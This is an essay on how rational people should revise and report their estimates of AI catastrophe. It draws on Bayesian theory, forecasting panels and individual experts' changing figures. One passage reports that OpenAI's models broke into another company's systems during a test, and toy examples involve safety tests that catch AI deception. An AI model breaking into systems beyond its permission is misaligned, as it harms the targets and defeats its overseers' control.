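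Dorst calls evidence ambiguous when it is rational to be unsure what it is rational to think. His example is a word search in which you have a few seconds to decide whether some English word fits a string with gaps, such as _A_R_T. If you spot "carrot", you know that one does. If you spot nothing, you may not know what to think, because there may be no word, or you may have missed one that the letters should have been enough for you to find.

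Zollman and Dorst (2024), in *Reflection, Introspection, and Book*, use a simple model with this structure. A fair coin is about to land. If it lands heads, a person will become certain of heads, and if it lands tails, they will stay at 50%. Their expected credence in heads is

0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 50% = 75%

although they start at 50%. If we replace heads with "there is a word", the person expects to become more confident, on average, that there is one.

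A person who is still at 50% could apparently work out that the coin landed tails, since heads would have made them certain. They can do this only if they know they are at 50%. The person in the model doesn't know their own credence, which sounds strange for a coin but less so for a word search, where people often have a vague feeling that something is there.

Dorst's standard for rationality is that evidence should be valuable, meaning that a person can expect to make decisions at least as good with it as without it. The person in the model meets this standard because they become certain of the truth if the coin lands heads and are no worse off than before if it lands tails. Dorst proves that, if rational updates are the ones that meet this standard, ambiguity is necessary and sufficient for a predictable shift to be rational.

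He applies this to politics in MIT News' *How do reasonable people disagree*. When people look for flaws in a study and find one, they have clear evidence against it. When they find nothing, their evidence may be ambiguous, because they could have missed a flaw. The same could happen with AI risk. If Ana scrutinizes every reassuring study but accepts the alarming ones without checking them, she will keep finding real flaws in the reassuring ones. She could expect to grow more worried, even though each step might look reasonable. Ben could do the opposite and expect to grow calmer.

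*Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization*, a LessWrong post, replies that the ambiguity disappears once people include their own searching in what they have beliefs about. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a word and you find half of the words that exist. You then have these credences before you start:

| | You find a word | You don't |
|---|---|---|
| There is a word | 25% | 25% |
| There is no word | 0% | 50% |

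If you find nothing, your credence should drop to 25 ÷ 75, or 33%. Your expected credence is then 0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 33% = 50%, so the drift is gone. To apply this, Ana would need to know roughly how often she misses flaws, and trust a study a little more each time she finds none.

This is a good answer when people know what they have observed and how reliable they are, but it doesn't refute Dorst's proof, which concerns people who lack that knowledge. A vague feeling that a word is there might be part of the evidence, and people can't always tell how strong that feeling is or how strong it should be.

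Zollman and Dorst find a further difficulty for people who don't know their own credences. Suppose such a person always acts on their credences and knows that they do. As soon as they offer 50 cents for a $1 ticket on heads, they can see that their credence is 50% and conclude that the coin landed tails. Making this correction removes the violation; otherwise, a bookmaker who watches their prices can take their money, unless he must fix all his bets beforehand. A person who knows their credences but plans to change them in an unbalanced way loses under every version of the betting argument that Zollman and Dorst consider.

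The violation can last only if the link between what people believe and what they do is unreliable. Zollman and Dorst suggest that sampling models from cognitive science describe such a link, though they haven't settled what coherence would mean for people who think that way.

P(doom) is an awkward case for both sides. Ana writes her number down, so she ought to be able to learn what she thinks by reading it. But when Christiano says his figures have half a significant digit, he is describing the unreliable link between opinion and number that Dorst's argument requires. Even so, that argument explains a gradual drift, but not a credence that keeps returning to the same two numbers.

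### When the old number was a mistake

Some people change their estimate because they conclude that their original reasoning was flawed. Carlsmith asks whether the evidence he received after publishing his 5% estimate in 2021 was worrying enough to justify more than doubling it. He answers "maybe," but says he may also just have been wrong. He added a note to the report saying that the figure was too low.

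Carlsmith warns people not to let a wish for consistency slow them in correcting an estimate. He imagines someone with Thorstad's tiny estimate who now finds an estimate of 20% more plausible, but is tempted to stay low because their old credence made such a rise almost impossible. He replies that the old estimate may have been far too low. He also cautions that the earlier self may have known something the present one has lost sight of, a point that resembles Spohn's principle.

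*My P(doom) is 17.42%*, from August 2026, corrects an earlier estimate in enough detail to separate the effect of each change. A year earlier, its writer had reached an inside view of 37.5% from a chain of arguments, then multiplied it by three discounts: 0.75 because past predictions of doom had failed, 0.2 because superforecasters thought the risk was very low, and 0.6 because AI developers and officials seemed unworried. The result was 3.38%. The table adds the later changes one at a time.

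| Change | P(doom) |
|---|---|
| Original estimate | 3.38% |
| Inside view raised to 42.22% | 3.80% |
| Discounts of 0.75 and 0.6 removed | 8.44% |
| Superforecasters averaged in instead of used as a discount | 17.42% |

For the last step, the writer gave 60% of the weight to the superforecasters' median estimate of 0.88%, which was for an AI catastrophe by 2050 that kills at least a tenth of humanity, and 40% to the inside view:

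0.6 × 0.88% + 0.4 × 42.22% = 17.42%

The writer called the discounts "Bayes factors", another name for likelihood ratios, but likelihood ratios multiply odds, not probabilities. Applied to the odds, the same three discounts would have made the original estimate 5.1% instead of 3.38%. If we treat the change in the inside view as evidence and apply it to the odds of the original 3.38%, the new estimate is about 4.1%. By either method, the new inside view accounts for less than one point of a 14-point rise.

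The rest is only partly a change of method, because some news also bore on the discounts. Leading AI companies had begun to warn publicly about loss of control, and more than 1,300 employees of such companies had signed a statement asking the US government to help pace AI progress. AI had also won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance, so it was a good reason to trust their judgment about AI less.

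Other reasons for the correction were available from the start. In a comment on the original essay, a government official said the writer vastly overestimated what top officials know, and recommended dropping those officials from the analysis. A year later the writer dropped them and called the old reasoning politically naive. Another commenter noticed that the discounts largely determined the result, and guessed that the writer might have picked different discounts if the result had been different. The writer had expected an answer between 1% and 5% before doing any calculation.

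Philosophers disagree about whether such a correction is irrational. Hedden argues in *Time-Slice Rationality* that when we judge whether someone is rational, we should treat their earlier and later selves much as we would two different people. On this view, the writer at 17.42% has no more duty to agree with the writer at 3.38% than with a stranger. Briggs thinks this goes too far, because people couldn't plan or reason over time unless their beliefs at different times had to fit together.

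Briggs allows people to correct their mistakes. If someone's estimate is 4% but the evidence supports 17%, staying at 4% to look consistent adds a second error to the first. Moving to 17% can be the right thing to do now, even though the two estimates together violate the constraint.

The earlier error lay partly in leaving out doubts about the method. In 2025, the writer could have asked what would happen to the estimate if the discounts for failed predictions and unworried insiders turned out to be unjustified. It would have risen to 37.5% × 0.2 = 7.5%. Giving that a 50% chance, and otherwise keeping the original figure, leads to

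0.5 × 7.5% + 0.5 × 3.38% = 5.4%

The writer would have had to expect other corrections in the opposite direction to justify staying at 3.38%. Carlsmith's case is similar, since he could have noticed in 2021 how he expected to feel about machines smarter than people. In both cases, the original number should have included the part of the correction that was predictable on average. Finding a flaw that nobody had reason to suspect, and that could as easily have moved the estimate down, is more like finding out the digit of π.

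The constraint applies again to the corrected number. The person who made the 17.42% estimate expects to keep changing it as new evidence and arguments arrive. They should therefore give at most a 35% chance that it will ever reach 50%, including any rise caused by finding more mistakes in their own method.

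## What do the recorded changes in estimates of AI catastrophe show?

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, put his p(doom) above 80% in December 2023, up from about 20% two years earlier. A Bayesian who starts at 20% has at most a 25% chance of ever reaching 80%. To get there, Hendrycks needed evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of at least 16, as strong as four failed safety tests like Ana's. That is a lot of evidence for two years, though OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 in that time.

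So Hendrycks's jump was unlikely in advance but well within what the theory allows, if both figures are probabilities of the same event. They may be about different events. A popular online list of p(doom) figures dates only the higher one, mentions the lower one in a footnote, and gives no deadline or definition of doom for either. If he had extinction in mind in 2021 and loss of control in 2023, some of the jump came from a change in definition rather than from evidence.

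### Two statements from one person

Few people have published two comparable estimates. The last column of this table gives the highest chance a Bayesian could have had of ever moving from the earlier figure to the later one, assuming the question stayed the same.

| Person | Earlier estimate | Later estimate | Same question? | Highest chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Carlsmith | 5% (2021) | Above 10% | Yes | 50% |
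| Liam Robins | 3.38% (2025) | 17.42% (2026) | Yes, but with a new method | 19% |
| Dan Hendrycks | About 20% (2021) | Above 80% (2023) | Unclear | 25% |
| Scott Aaronson | 2% (2023) | 5–50% (2026) | Probably not | – |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% (2024) | 10% within a decade (2026) | No | – |

Robins wrote the essay that corrected his own discounts, and even his starting estimate is slightly uncertain. Robins (2025) is titled *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why*, but *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (Robins, 2026) gives the earlier figure as 3.38%. Starting from 2.76% would lower the limit from 19% to 16%.

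Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, seems to have become far more worried, though his two estimates may not cover the same scenarios. Astral Codex Ten (2023), the blog of the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, listed him at 2% in March 2023, with no definition of doom next to the figure. In an October 2026 interview he gave 5–50%, but said the answer depended on the definition of doom and that he was counting all kinds of scenarios in which humans doom themselves and AI plays a causal role. If the comparable figure today is 5%, a Bayesian starting from 2% had at most a 40% chance of reaching it, and if it is 50%, at most a 4% chance.

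Hinton's figures are compatible with no change. In June 2024 he gave two estimates, more than 50% as his own impression and 10–20% after taking other people's views into account. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) still put his estimate at 10–20% in September 2026, along with his remark that such numbers are wild guesses. That month he also told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). He could hold both of these 2026 estimates if he expected at least half of the risk to fall in the next ten years. Comparing the 50% from 2024 with the 10% from 2026 would wrongly suggest that his estimate had collapsed.

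Reporting errors can also make estimates appear to change. In September 2025 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". A year later, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) described this as his estimate of human extinction. The online list dates a 5–50% estimate by Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, to May 2025, but Legg gave it in a written interview on LessWrong in May 2011.

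The three pairs of estimates that may be comparable all show rises, and none is too large to be compatible with Bayesian updating. They can't show whether these people's estimates also go back and forth, because two estimates can't contain a reversal, and a single discovery could explain almost any change between them. The evidence for frequent swings is still mostly self-reports from people like Christiano and Carlsmith.

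### Four months of argument, little movement

Panels avoid some of these problems because their organizers fix the question and the deadline. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs surveys and tournaments on long-term risks, held its first large panel from June to October 2022. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes how the panel brought together superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. The institute rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments.

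The superforecasters thought an AI catastrophe was much less likely than the AI experts did. The median superforecaster gave a 2.1% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100, meaning the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and a 0.38% chance that it would cause extinction. Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* gives the AI experts' figures as 12% and 3%.

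Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side changed the other's views much over four months of discussion. They find this puzzling if the participants were Bayesians weighing evidence, but less so if they were looking for confirmation of what they already thought.

The result doesn't quite prove that the participants made a mistake. Kartik and colleagues showed that two Bayesians who agree on how to interpret the evidence each expect it to bring the other's estimate closer to their own. But the participants may have learned little that was new to them, or may have disagreed about how to interpret the evidence. If they did make a mistake, it was probably changing their estimates too little rather than too much.

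The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in 2023 with 22 people chosen because they disagreed. It reports that the experts in the "concerned" group put the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the "skeptical" group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) reports that participants each spent 25 to 100 hours on the project and that the disagreement persisted.

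By mid-2025, 38 of the questions from the 2022 tournament had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate on them, so their short-term record doesn't settle which side should have changed its estimates.

### Did the experts become less worried?

Since 2025 the institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public about once a month. The panel at first left most questions about catastrophic risk to separate projects, so the nearest earlier measurement to compare with its forecasts from May and June 2026 is the 2022 tournament.

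The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) summarizes that survey and gives the experts' forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress. The institute published the experts' overall medians separately. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article, gives the superforecasters' medians. All figures below are for an AI catastrophe that kills at least about a tenth of humanity.

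| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | – | – | 2.1% |
| Superforecasters, 2026 | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |
| AI experts, 2022 | – | – | 12% |
| Experts, 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, 2026, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, 2026, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The superforecasters' median rose by 0.3 points in almost four years, during which nearly everything most people know about in modern AI happened. The experts' median appears to have fallen by more than half.

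That fall probably came from a change of experts. About 42% of the experts in the 2022 tournament had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where AI risk is a common concern, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The 2026 panel recruited its experts differently. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that roughly half of the variation in the panel's expert forecasts comes from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. With that much disagreement, replacing some of the experts can easily move the median by several points.

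The conditional forecasts are more useful for judging future changes. An expert who holds the median figures gives catastrophe by 2100 a 5% probability today, and would raise that to 10% on learning that AI progress has been rapid. If such experts double their estimates in 2030, they may just be following their earlier conditional forecasts. According to Bloomberg's account, the superforecasters' estimates also roughly doubled when they assumed rapid progress.

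### The same people, nine months apart

Measuring volatility requires asking the same people the same question more than once. The Forecasting Research Institute did this with a question about AI's importance, as described in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). In the summer of 2025 and again in April or May 2026, panelists gave probabilities for how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, on a scale where credit cards are level 7, electricity is level 8 and agriculture is level 9.

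Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The averages rose only slightly, but about 15% of participants raised their expected level by more than one point, and 11% lowered it by more than one point.

How large a change appears also depends on how the estimates are summarized. The experts' average rose by only a fifth of a level, but the share who considered level 8 the most likely outcome rose from 38% to 53%. A person who splits their probability almost evenly between two levels can change their "most likely" answer by moving a single percentage point.

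A large effect on society can be good or bad, so none of this measures p(doom). Some of the individual changes are probably also reporting noise. To find out how much, the institute would have to ask people again after a week or two, when they had had little time to really change their minds.

### A median can drift when nobody makes a mistake

Even when the same people answer every time, their median estimate doesn't have to behave like one person's credence. Suppose Ana joins a large panel in which everyone starts at 20%. Each member sees the result of a different safety test, as reliable as Ana's, and the results are independent of one another given whether the catastrophe is coming.

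If it is coming, about 60% of the tests catch deception. Most members therefore rise to 33.3%, and so does the median. If it isn't coming, about 70% of the tests come back clean, and the median falls to 12.5%. Before the tests, the expected median is

0.2 × 33.3% + 0.8 × 12.5% = 6.7% + 10% = 16.7%

Every panel member can predict that the median will fall by 3.3 points on average, even though each expects no average change in their own credence. An analyst who applied conservation of expected evidence to the median would infer a bias that no member has.

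In this example, the expected value of the panel's mean stays at 20% because everyone agrees on how likely each result is. Real panelists disagree about those probabilities. Ana expects Ben's credence to rise and Ben expects hers to fall, so they will usually disagree about which way the mean is likely to move.

### Wording and format

The panel's answers depend heavily on what counts as a catastrophe. The panel also forecast the chance of a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave this 70% and the median expert 62%. So superforecasters gave a higher probability than experts did to a disaster of this size, but less than half the experts' probability to AI killing a tenth of humanity.

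Another study published the same summer gave much higher estimates, using a looser definition of catastrophe. The University of Queensland (2026) reported that experts considered 18 of 24 AI-related risks more than 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes within five years if nobody acts to reduce them. A catastrophic outcome could be a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or a global collapse of democracy. The institute's experts gave 0.3% for their much worse outcome by 2030. A newspaper reader who saw both results might conclude that expert opinion had changed sharply in a month.

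Older surveys of AI researchers had similar problems. In 2023, AI Impacts, the research group behind Grace's surveys, asked some respondents how likely AI was to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment within 100 years. Their mean answer was 14.4%, compared with 16.2% for the version without a deadline, and the median was 5% for both. But respondents expected AI to match humans at every task by 2047 and to automate all human labor only by 2116. An AI that can do every task should be able to do every job, so the 69-year gap is hard to explain.

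Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reproduces a survey of researchers from December 2024 with a median of 10% for extinction or extreme disempowerment. That is double AI Impacts' 5% from a year earlier, but the increase could come from a different group of respondents and a different question rather than from researchers revising their estimates.

The largest effect comes from how people give very small probabilities. When the Forecasting Research Institute tried different ways of asking the public about extinction, the median answer was 5% with one phrasing and 1 in 15 million with another, a 750,000-fold difference. If one person gave the lower answer and then the higher one a week later, and meant both as credences, a Bayesian would have had at most a 1 in 750,000 chance of making that change. Much more likely, neither answer was a settled credence.

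Even a careful survey can be unclear about what its numbers mean. The institute asked its panelists about slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and first reported their answers as the chances of each scenario. A critic pointed out that reality might not match any of the scenarios, so the answers could at most be the chances that each would be the *best* match. The institute agreed to correct this. The critic then noticed that the question asked what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario in 2030, which may not be a probability. Suppose Ana is certain that 70% of panelists will choose "moderate" and 30% will choose "rapid". Her answer for "rapid" is 30%, even though she thinks it has no chance of being the most popular choice.

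### Is there a continuous record?

Since September 2026, the institute's Automated AI Risk Outlook has regularly asked four leading language models for the probability of various catastrophes and published the median. At launch, the median probability of an AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. When Harford wrote about the project a few weeks later, the figure for 2050 was below 5%.

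A change of that size would be normal for a Bayesian. Someone at 6% should expect a total movement of 0.0564. If the evidence arrives evenly until 2050, that is about 0.0002 a month, or a typical monthly change of 1.4 percentage points.

But the series is a median of four models' answers, not one forecaster's credence. Those answers ranged from 1.5% to 7.5% for 2050, and the institute replaces models as better ones appear. Suppose the middle two were 5.5% and 6.5%. Replacing the lowest model with another at 7.5% would raise the median from 6% to 7%, even if nothing had happened in the world and no model had changed its answer. A test for volatility would need to follow one version of one model over time and ask it more than once on the same day, to measure the noise in its answers.

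Forecasting platforms and betting markets may offer longer records, but their numbers can be poor measures of what people believe. Nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will go extinct, so the price of that bet can stay very low whatever traders believe. Sites that award points have the same problem, because a forecaster who gives extinction a probability of zero will get the best possible score in every future where anyone can check it. A market on the death of a tenth of humanity could pay most of its winners, but a bet on whether this happens by 2100 would tie up their money for decades. Changes in such prices may reflect interest rates, or who was trading that week, as much as anyone's opinion of the danger.

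### Forecast dates that moved both ways

The best public record of frequent revisions concerns when advanced AI will arrive. In 2025, the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads, moved its estimated dates later, mainly because a new model of AI progress assumed that AI would speed up research less before it could fully automate coding. Early in 2026, it moved them earlier again.

These revisions are easier to evaluate than most changes in p(doom) because the forecasters publish their reasoning with their numbers. That reasoning shows that much of the 2025 shift to later dates came from rethinking rather than from news. Such a shift meets the standard for changing one's mind by thinking if the forecasters had no reason to expect the new model to give later dates.

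The revisions are also small compared with the uncertainty in the forecasts. In January 2026, Kokotajlo gave superintelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 90% chance of arriving by 2195. For his colleague Eli Lifland, the corresponding dates were 2028 and 2165. The bounds on credences don't apply to dates, since dates have no upper limit, and shifts of a year or two in a range this wide don't indicate a mistake.

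### Who reports a change?

The people whose estimates become public are not representative of everyone who has one, because people who spend their careers on a risk, or attend a meeting about it, tend to think it is serious. Attendees of a 2026 summit on existential risk gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. In 2023, nine forecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe killing most of humanity by 2200 at 30.5%, according to The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026). The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave 2.1% for a less severe outcome.

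Selection is even stronger for changes in estimates. The interview show that announced Noah Smith's tenfold rise also ran an episode about an American streamer in February 2026, titled "Destiny Raises His P(Doom) At The End". An episode about a guest whose estimate stayed the same would be harder to promote. Most people whose estimate is stable have no reason to tell anyone, though in September 2026 the founder of 15.ai, a speech synthesis website, tweeted that his estimate of less than 1% "hasn't changed much".

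The online list that includes Hendrycks has about 40 names. If 40 Bayesians all started at 20%, as many as ten on average could reach 80% at some point. The fact that one person on the list did so is therefore no evidence that he reasoned badly.

People's public estimates may also differ from their credences. The philosopher Carissa Véliz told The Irish Times that for some people a high estimate might partly be a marketing strategy. By contrast, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that AI executives choose measured words for the press and express fear in private, International Business Times reports. If either is right, a person's public estimate can change with their audience even when their credence stays the same.

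A person's views can also change while their estimate stays the same. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes this point. One person may have a high p(doom) because they think the world can't prevent catastrophe, and another because they think it can but won't. Someone could switch from one view to the other, and completely change what they think governments should do, while still saying 80%.

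### When everyone moves at once

In the summer of 2026, many people had the same reasons to become more worried. In late July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another company, Hugging Face, during a test, and other developers then reported similar incidents. Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's estimate followed in September. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an online panic in which millions of people discovered that AI researchers discuss the probability of extinction.

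If a thousand people raised their p(doom) that summer, they were reacting to the same few events, so their increases are only slightly stronger evidence of a mistake than one person's increase would be.

Repeated surprises in the same direction are better evidence of a mistake. In late 2025 the panel's median expert predicted that the best AI would solve 14% of the problems on a hard programming test in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that this was only five problems out of 15, two more than the earlier models had solved between them, so the result was weaker evidence than it looked. But an earlier study by the institute also found that experts and superforecasters had underestimated AI progress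 on three other tests.

An expert who knows this history should expect progress to be faster than their first guess, and adjust p(doom) now instead of waiting for the next surprise. The panel's conditional forecasts suggest how large that adjustment should be. To keep the sum simple, suppose an expert considers only slow and rapid progress, with a 2% and a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2100. An overall estimate of 5% then implies a 37.5% chance of rapid progress:

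0.375 × 10% + 0.625 × 2% = 3.75% + 1.25% = 5%

Raising the chance of rapid progress to 50% would bring the estimate to 6%, and even certainty would bring it only to 10%. If this expert instead raised the estimate to 30% after a series of impressive test scores, faster progress alone could not explain the rise. Either they had also learned something about how dangerous such AI would be, or their original 10% did not match what they would believe once rapid progress came.

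## What should someone with an unstable estimate report and do?

Suppose a journalist asks Ana for her p(doom). Over the past five days her estimates have been 12%, 25%, 15%, 30% and 18%, though she learned nothing relevant in that time. She could give today's 18%, her average of 20%, a range of 12–30%, or a single number with a note on how firmly she holds it.

### What each format tells the listener

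Today's lower number is easy to misread because anyone who heard 30% yesterday will assume that Ana has had good news. The average of her answers is less noisy, but it responds slowly to real news and hides how much her answers vary. A range such as "12–30%" shows the variation, but it could describe her daily answers, the estimates she thinks reasonable people could defend, or where she expects her estimate to be after another year of evidence.

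A reader of Christiano's 2023 post suggested that he treat his daily answers as random draws around an underlying credence. He could report that his mean is 50% and his answers usually fall between 33% and 66%. Anyone who later heard him say 66% would know not to read much into it. But that range describes only how noisy his answers are. Another reader asked how far his numbers would move if he were a superforecaster who had thought hard about all the public information, and compared this to the VIX, an index of how much investors expect the stock market to move.

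The second reader was asking about resilience, which is how little a person expects a credence to change with more evidence or thought. Someone who has studied AI risk for ten years may give answers that vary by ten points and still expect their average to stay the same after another month of study. Someone who once said 10% and has repeated it out of habit gives stable answers, but might move to 30% after an afternoon's reading.

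Lewis (2020), in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, recommends giving an exact best guess and then its resilience. In one of his examples, someone reports a 12% chance of famine and adds that another five hours of work would probably move the estimate by six percentage points. People can check such a statement by doing the work and seeing how far the estimate moves.

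They can also check these figures against conservation of expected evidence. In another of Lewis's examples, an hour's thought would move an estimate of 37% "up or down by a factor of 2", to 74% or 18.5%. These can't be equally likely, because their average would then be about 46%. For the average to be 37%, the rise must have a one in three chance and the fall a two in three chance.

Lewis objects to vaguer reports, such as "roughly 40%" or "fairly unlikely", because they lose information. In the studies he cites, rounding forecasts into seven bins made even mediocre forecasters' predictions significantly less accurate. Rounding to the nearest 10% significantly reduced accuracy only for superforecasters, though he suspects it also reduced accuracy for the others by an amount too small to detect.

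Those forecasts were about questions that resolve soon. Rounding matters much less for an estimate as noisy as Christiano's. His three answers have a variance of about 0.018, and rounding to the nearest 10% would add about 0.0008, an increase of less than 5%. He loses little by claiming only half a significant figure, but his listeners still don't learn how much he expects to change his mind.

Precise numbers can also mislead. One commenter on Lewis's proposal worried that a stranger in a pub would take "12.4%" as a sign of expertise. The note about resilience is meant to prevent this, but headline writers usually leave it out. Ana might tell the journalist, "I think the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 is about 20%. My answers vary between 12% and 30%. A week's work would probably move my average by five points." If the journalist prints only the first sentence,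 readers will still know the outcome and the deadline.

### Two people at 10%

Resilience matters most when someone can postpone a decision. Suppose Ana and Ben both currently estimate a 10% chance of catastrophe. Ana thinks next year's safety research has a 25% chance of raising her estimate to 34% and a 75% chance of lowering it to 2%. Ben thinks the research is equally likely to move his estimate to 11% or 9%. Each person's expected future estimate is 10%.

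Suppose a precaution costs 6 units and would prevent a loss of 100 units if the catastrophe is coming. It is worth buying at any credence above 6%, so both should buy it if they must decide today. Now suppose they can instead wait a year for free.

| | Expected cost of acting now | Expected cost of waiting, then deciding |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6 | 0.25 × 6 + 0.75 × 2 = 3 |
| Ben | 6 | 6 |

Ana will buy the precaution if her estimate rises to 34%. If it falls to 2%, she will skip it and accept an expected loss of 2 units. Waiting is therefore worth 3 units to her, but nothing to Ben, who will buy the precaution whatever he learns. If a year's delay costs 1 unit, Ana should wait and Ben should act now. If it costs 4, both should act now.

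The decision also depends on the size of the loss. If the loss were 1,000 units, the precaution would be worth buying at any probability above 0.6%, so Ana would buy it even at 2% and would gain nothing by waiting. This is why a doctoral researcher commenting on Gary Marcus's blog proposes working out decision thresholds before estimating p(doom).

Political scientist Jeffrey Friedman and economist Richard Zeckhauser discuss real decisions of this kind in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (2017). In the fall of 2010, officials told President Obama that Osama bin Laden might be living in a compound in Pakistan, and he asked for more information. By the following spring they had run out of ways to get it, and bin Laden might have left at any time. Obama ordered a raid on the compound, although his advisers' estimates of the chance that bin Laden was there went as low as 30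 or 40%. In 2007, analysts were virtually certain that a Syrian reactor was part of a weapons program, but President Bush didn't attack it. One reason was that the reactor was years from producing weapons-grade material, so there was time to learn more.

Friedman and Zeckhauser distinguish resilience, which they call responsiveness to new information, from the reliability of the evidence and the range of reasonable opinion. They gave 223 national security professionals invented scenarios, such as a possible hostage rescue, and varied what the analysts in them reported about each factor. All three affected how the professionals judged the decisions.

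A resilient estimate can still rest on poor evidence. Friedman and Zeckhauser's example is the chance of war between the United States and China by 2030. Any answer is speculative, but more study is unlikely to change it in time to matter. Ben's 10% could be like this if he thinks dangerous AI will give no warning.

Ana's plan to wait also assumes she will be able to act once the evidence arrives. *Radical Optionality* argues that governments need years to build the institutions for overseeing transformative AI, so they can't wait until it exists to start. Someone with a low-resilience estimate could therefore support building those institutions now while postponing a costly restriction.

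### Would a range be more honest?

Ana's statement to the journalist still requires a best guess. Some philosophers think evidence can be too thin to support one. On their view, Ana should have an imprecise credence, a set of probabilities such as everything from 10% to 40%, rather than a single number. Her evidence may rule out 1% and 90% without giving her any reason to prefer 20% to 25%. This would also make her volatility look less serious, because when someone demands a number, she picks one from the set, and she can pick a different one tomorrow without having changed her mind.

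In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) proposes a related format that separates randomness from ignorance. Suppose a die has a star on one side, two blank sides, and three sides you haven't seen. At least one side in six has a star, so your "Belief" in rolling a star is 17%. As many as four sides could have one, so the "Plausibility" of a star is 67%. If you judge only by the three sides you have seen, the probability is 33%.

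Lohn proposes that experts divide 100% between evidence for catastrophe, evidence against it, and ignorance. Their p(doom) is then the first share divided by the sum of the first two. An expert who answers 25%, 75% and 0% has a p(doom) of 25%, and so does one who answers 0.1%, 0.3% and 99.6%. The second expert's number is much more fragile, because moving only 0.2 percentage points from ignorance to evidence for catastrophe would double it to 50%.

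Ranges are hard to update because new evidence doesn't always narrow them. Suppose Ana puts the probability of AI catastrophe at 10–40%, then finds deception in a safety test, which favors catastrophe with a likelihood ratio of 2. Applying the ratio to each end gives 18–57%, so her range is wider even though she has learned something. If her range had included every probability strictly between 0% and 100%, no likelihood ratio would narrow it.

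Lohn's format has a similar problem when analysts combine evidence. Suppose two independent experts put catastrophe at 15% and 20% and claim no ignorance. One standard rule gives a combined Belief and Plausibility of 4.2% each, while another gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. Lohn acknowledges that this variation is an important shortcoming.

Acting on a range is harder still. A precaution that costs 20 units and would prevent a loss of 100 is worth buying if the probability of that loss is 40%, but not if it is 10%. Ana could decide to buy it only if it is worth buying at every probability in her range, or she could plan for the highest one. She would act like someone at 10% under the first rule and like someone at 40% under the second.

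Ana may also turn down a guaranteed profit. Suppose someone offers her a ticket for $30 that pays $100 if catastrophe occurs, and then one for $65 that pays $100 if it doesn't. Together they cost $95 and are certain to pay $100. With a range of 10–40%, she may reasonably refuse each of them. Anyone with a single credence would buy at least one, since the first is worth buying if that credence is above 30% and the second if it is below 35%. Defenders of imprecise credences can reply that Ana should consider both offers together, but this helps only if she knows that the second is coming.

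In *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that people can always condense a range into a single, clearer estimate. If Ana thinks 10% and 40% are equally likely to be the right number, her credence is 25%. A defender of imprecision will answer that she has no such weights. Still, when she decides whether to pay 20 units, she has to act as if the probability were above 20% or below it. The ends of her range may also change from day to day, just as her single number did. A range is a good way to tell people how little she knows, but she still needs a number for decisions like this one.

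### Writing down updates in advance

Ana can find some of her inconsistencies before the evidence arrives. Suppose a company will soon publish an audit of its next model. She lists the possible results, estimates how likely each one is, and writes down what her p(doom) would be after seeing each result.

| Audit result | Chance | P(doom) after it, first draft | P(doom) after it, revised |
|---|---|---|---|
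| Serious deception | 30% | 40% | 40% |
| Minor problems | 50% | 20% | 17% |
| No problems | 20% | 15% | 7.5% |
| Weighted average | | 25% | 22% |

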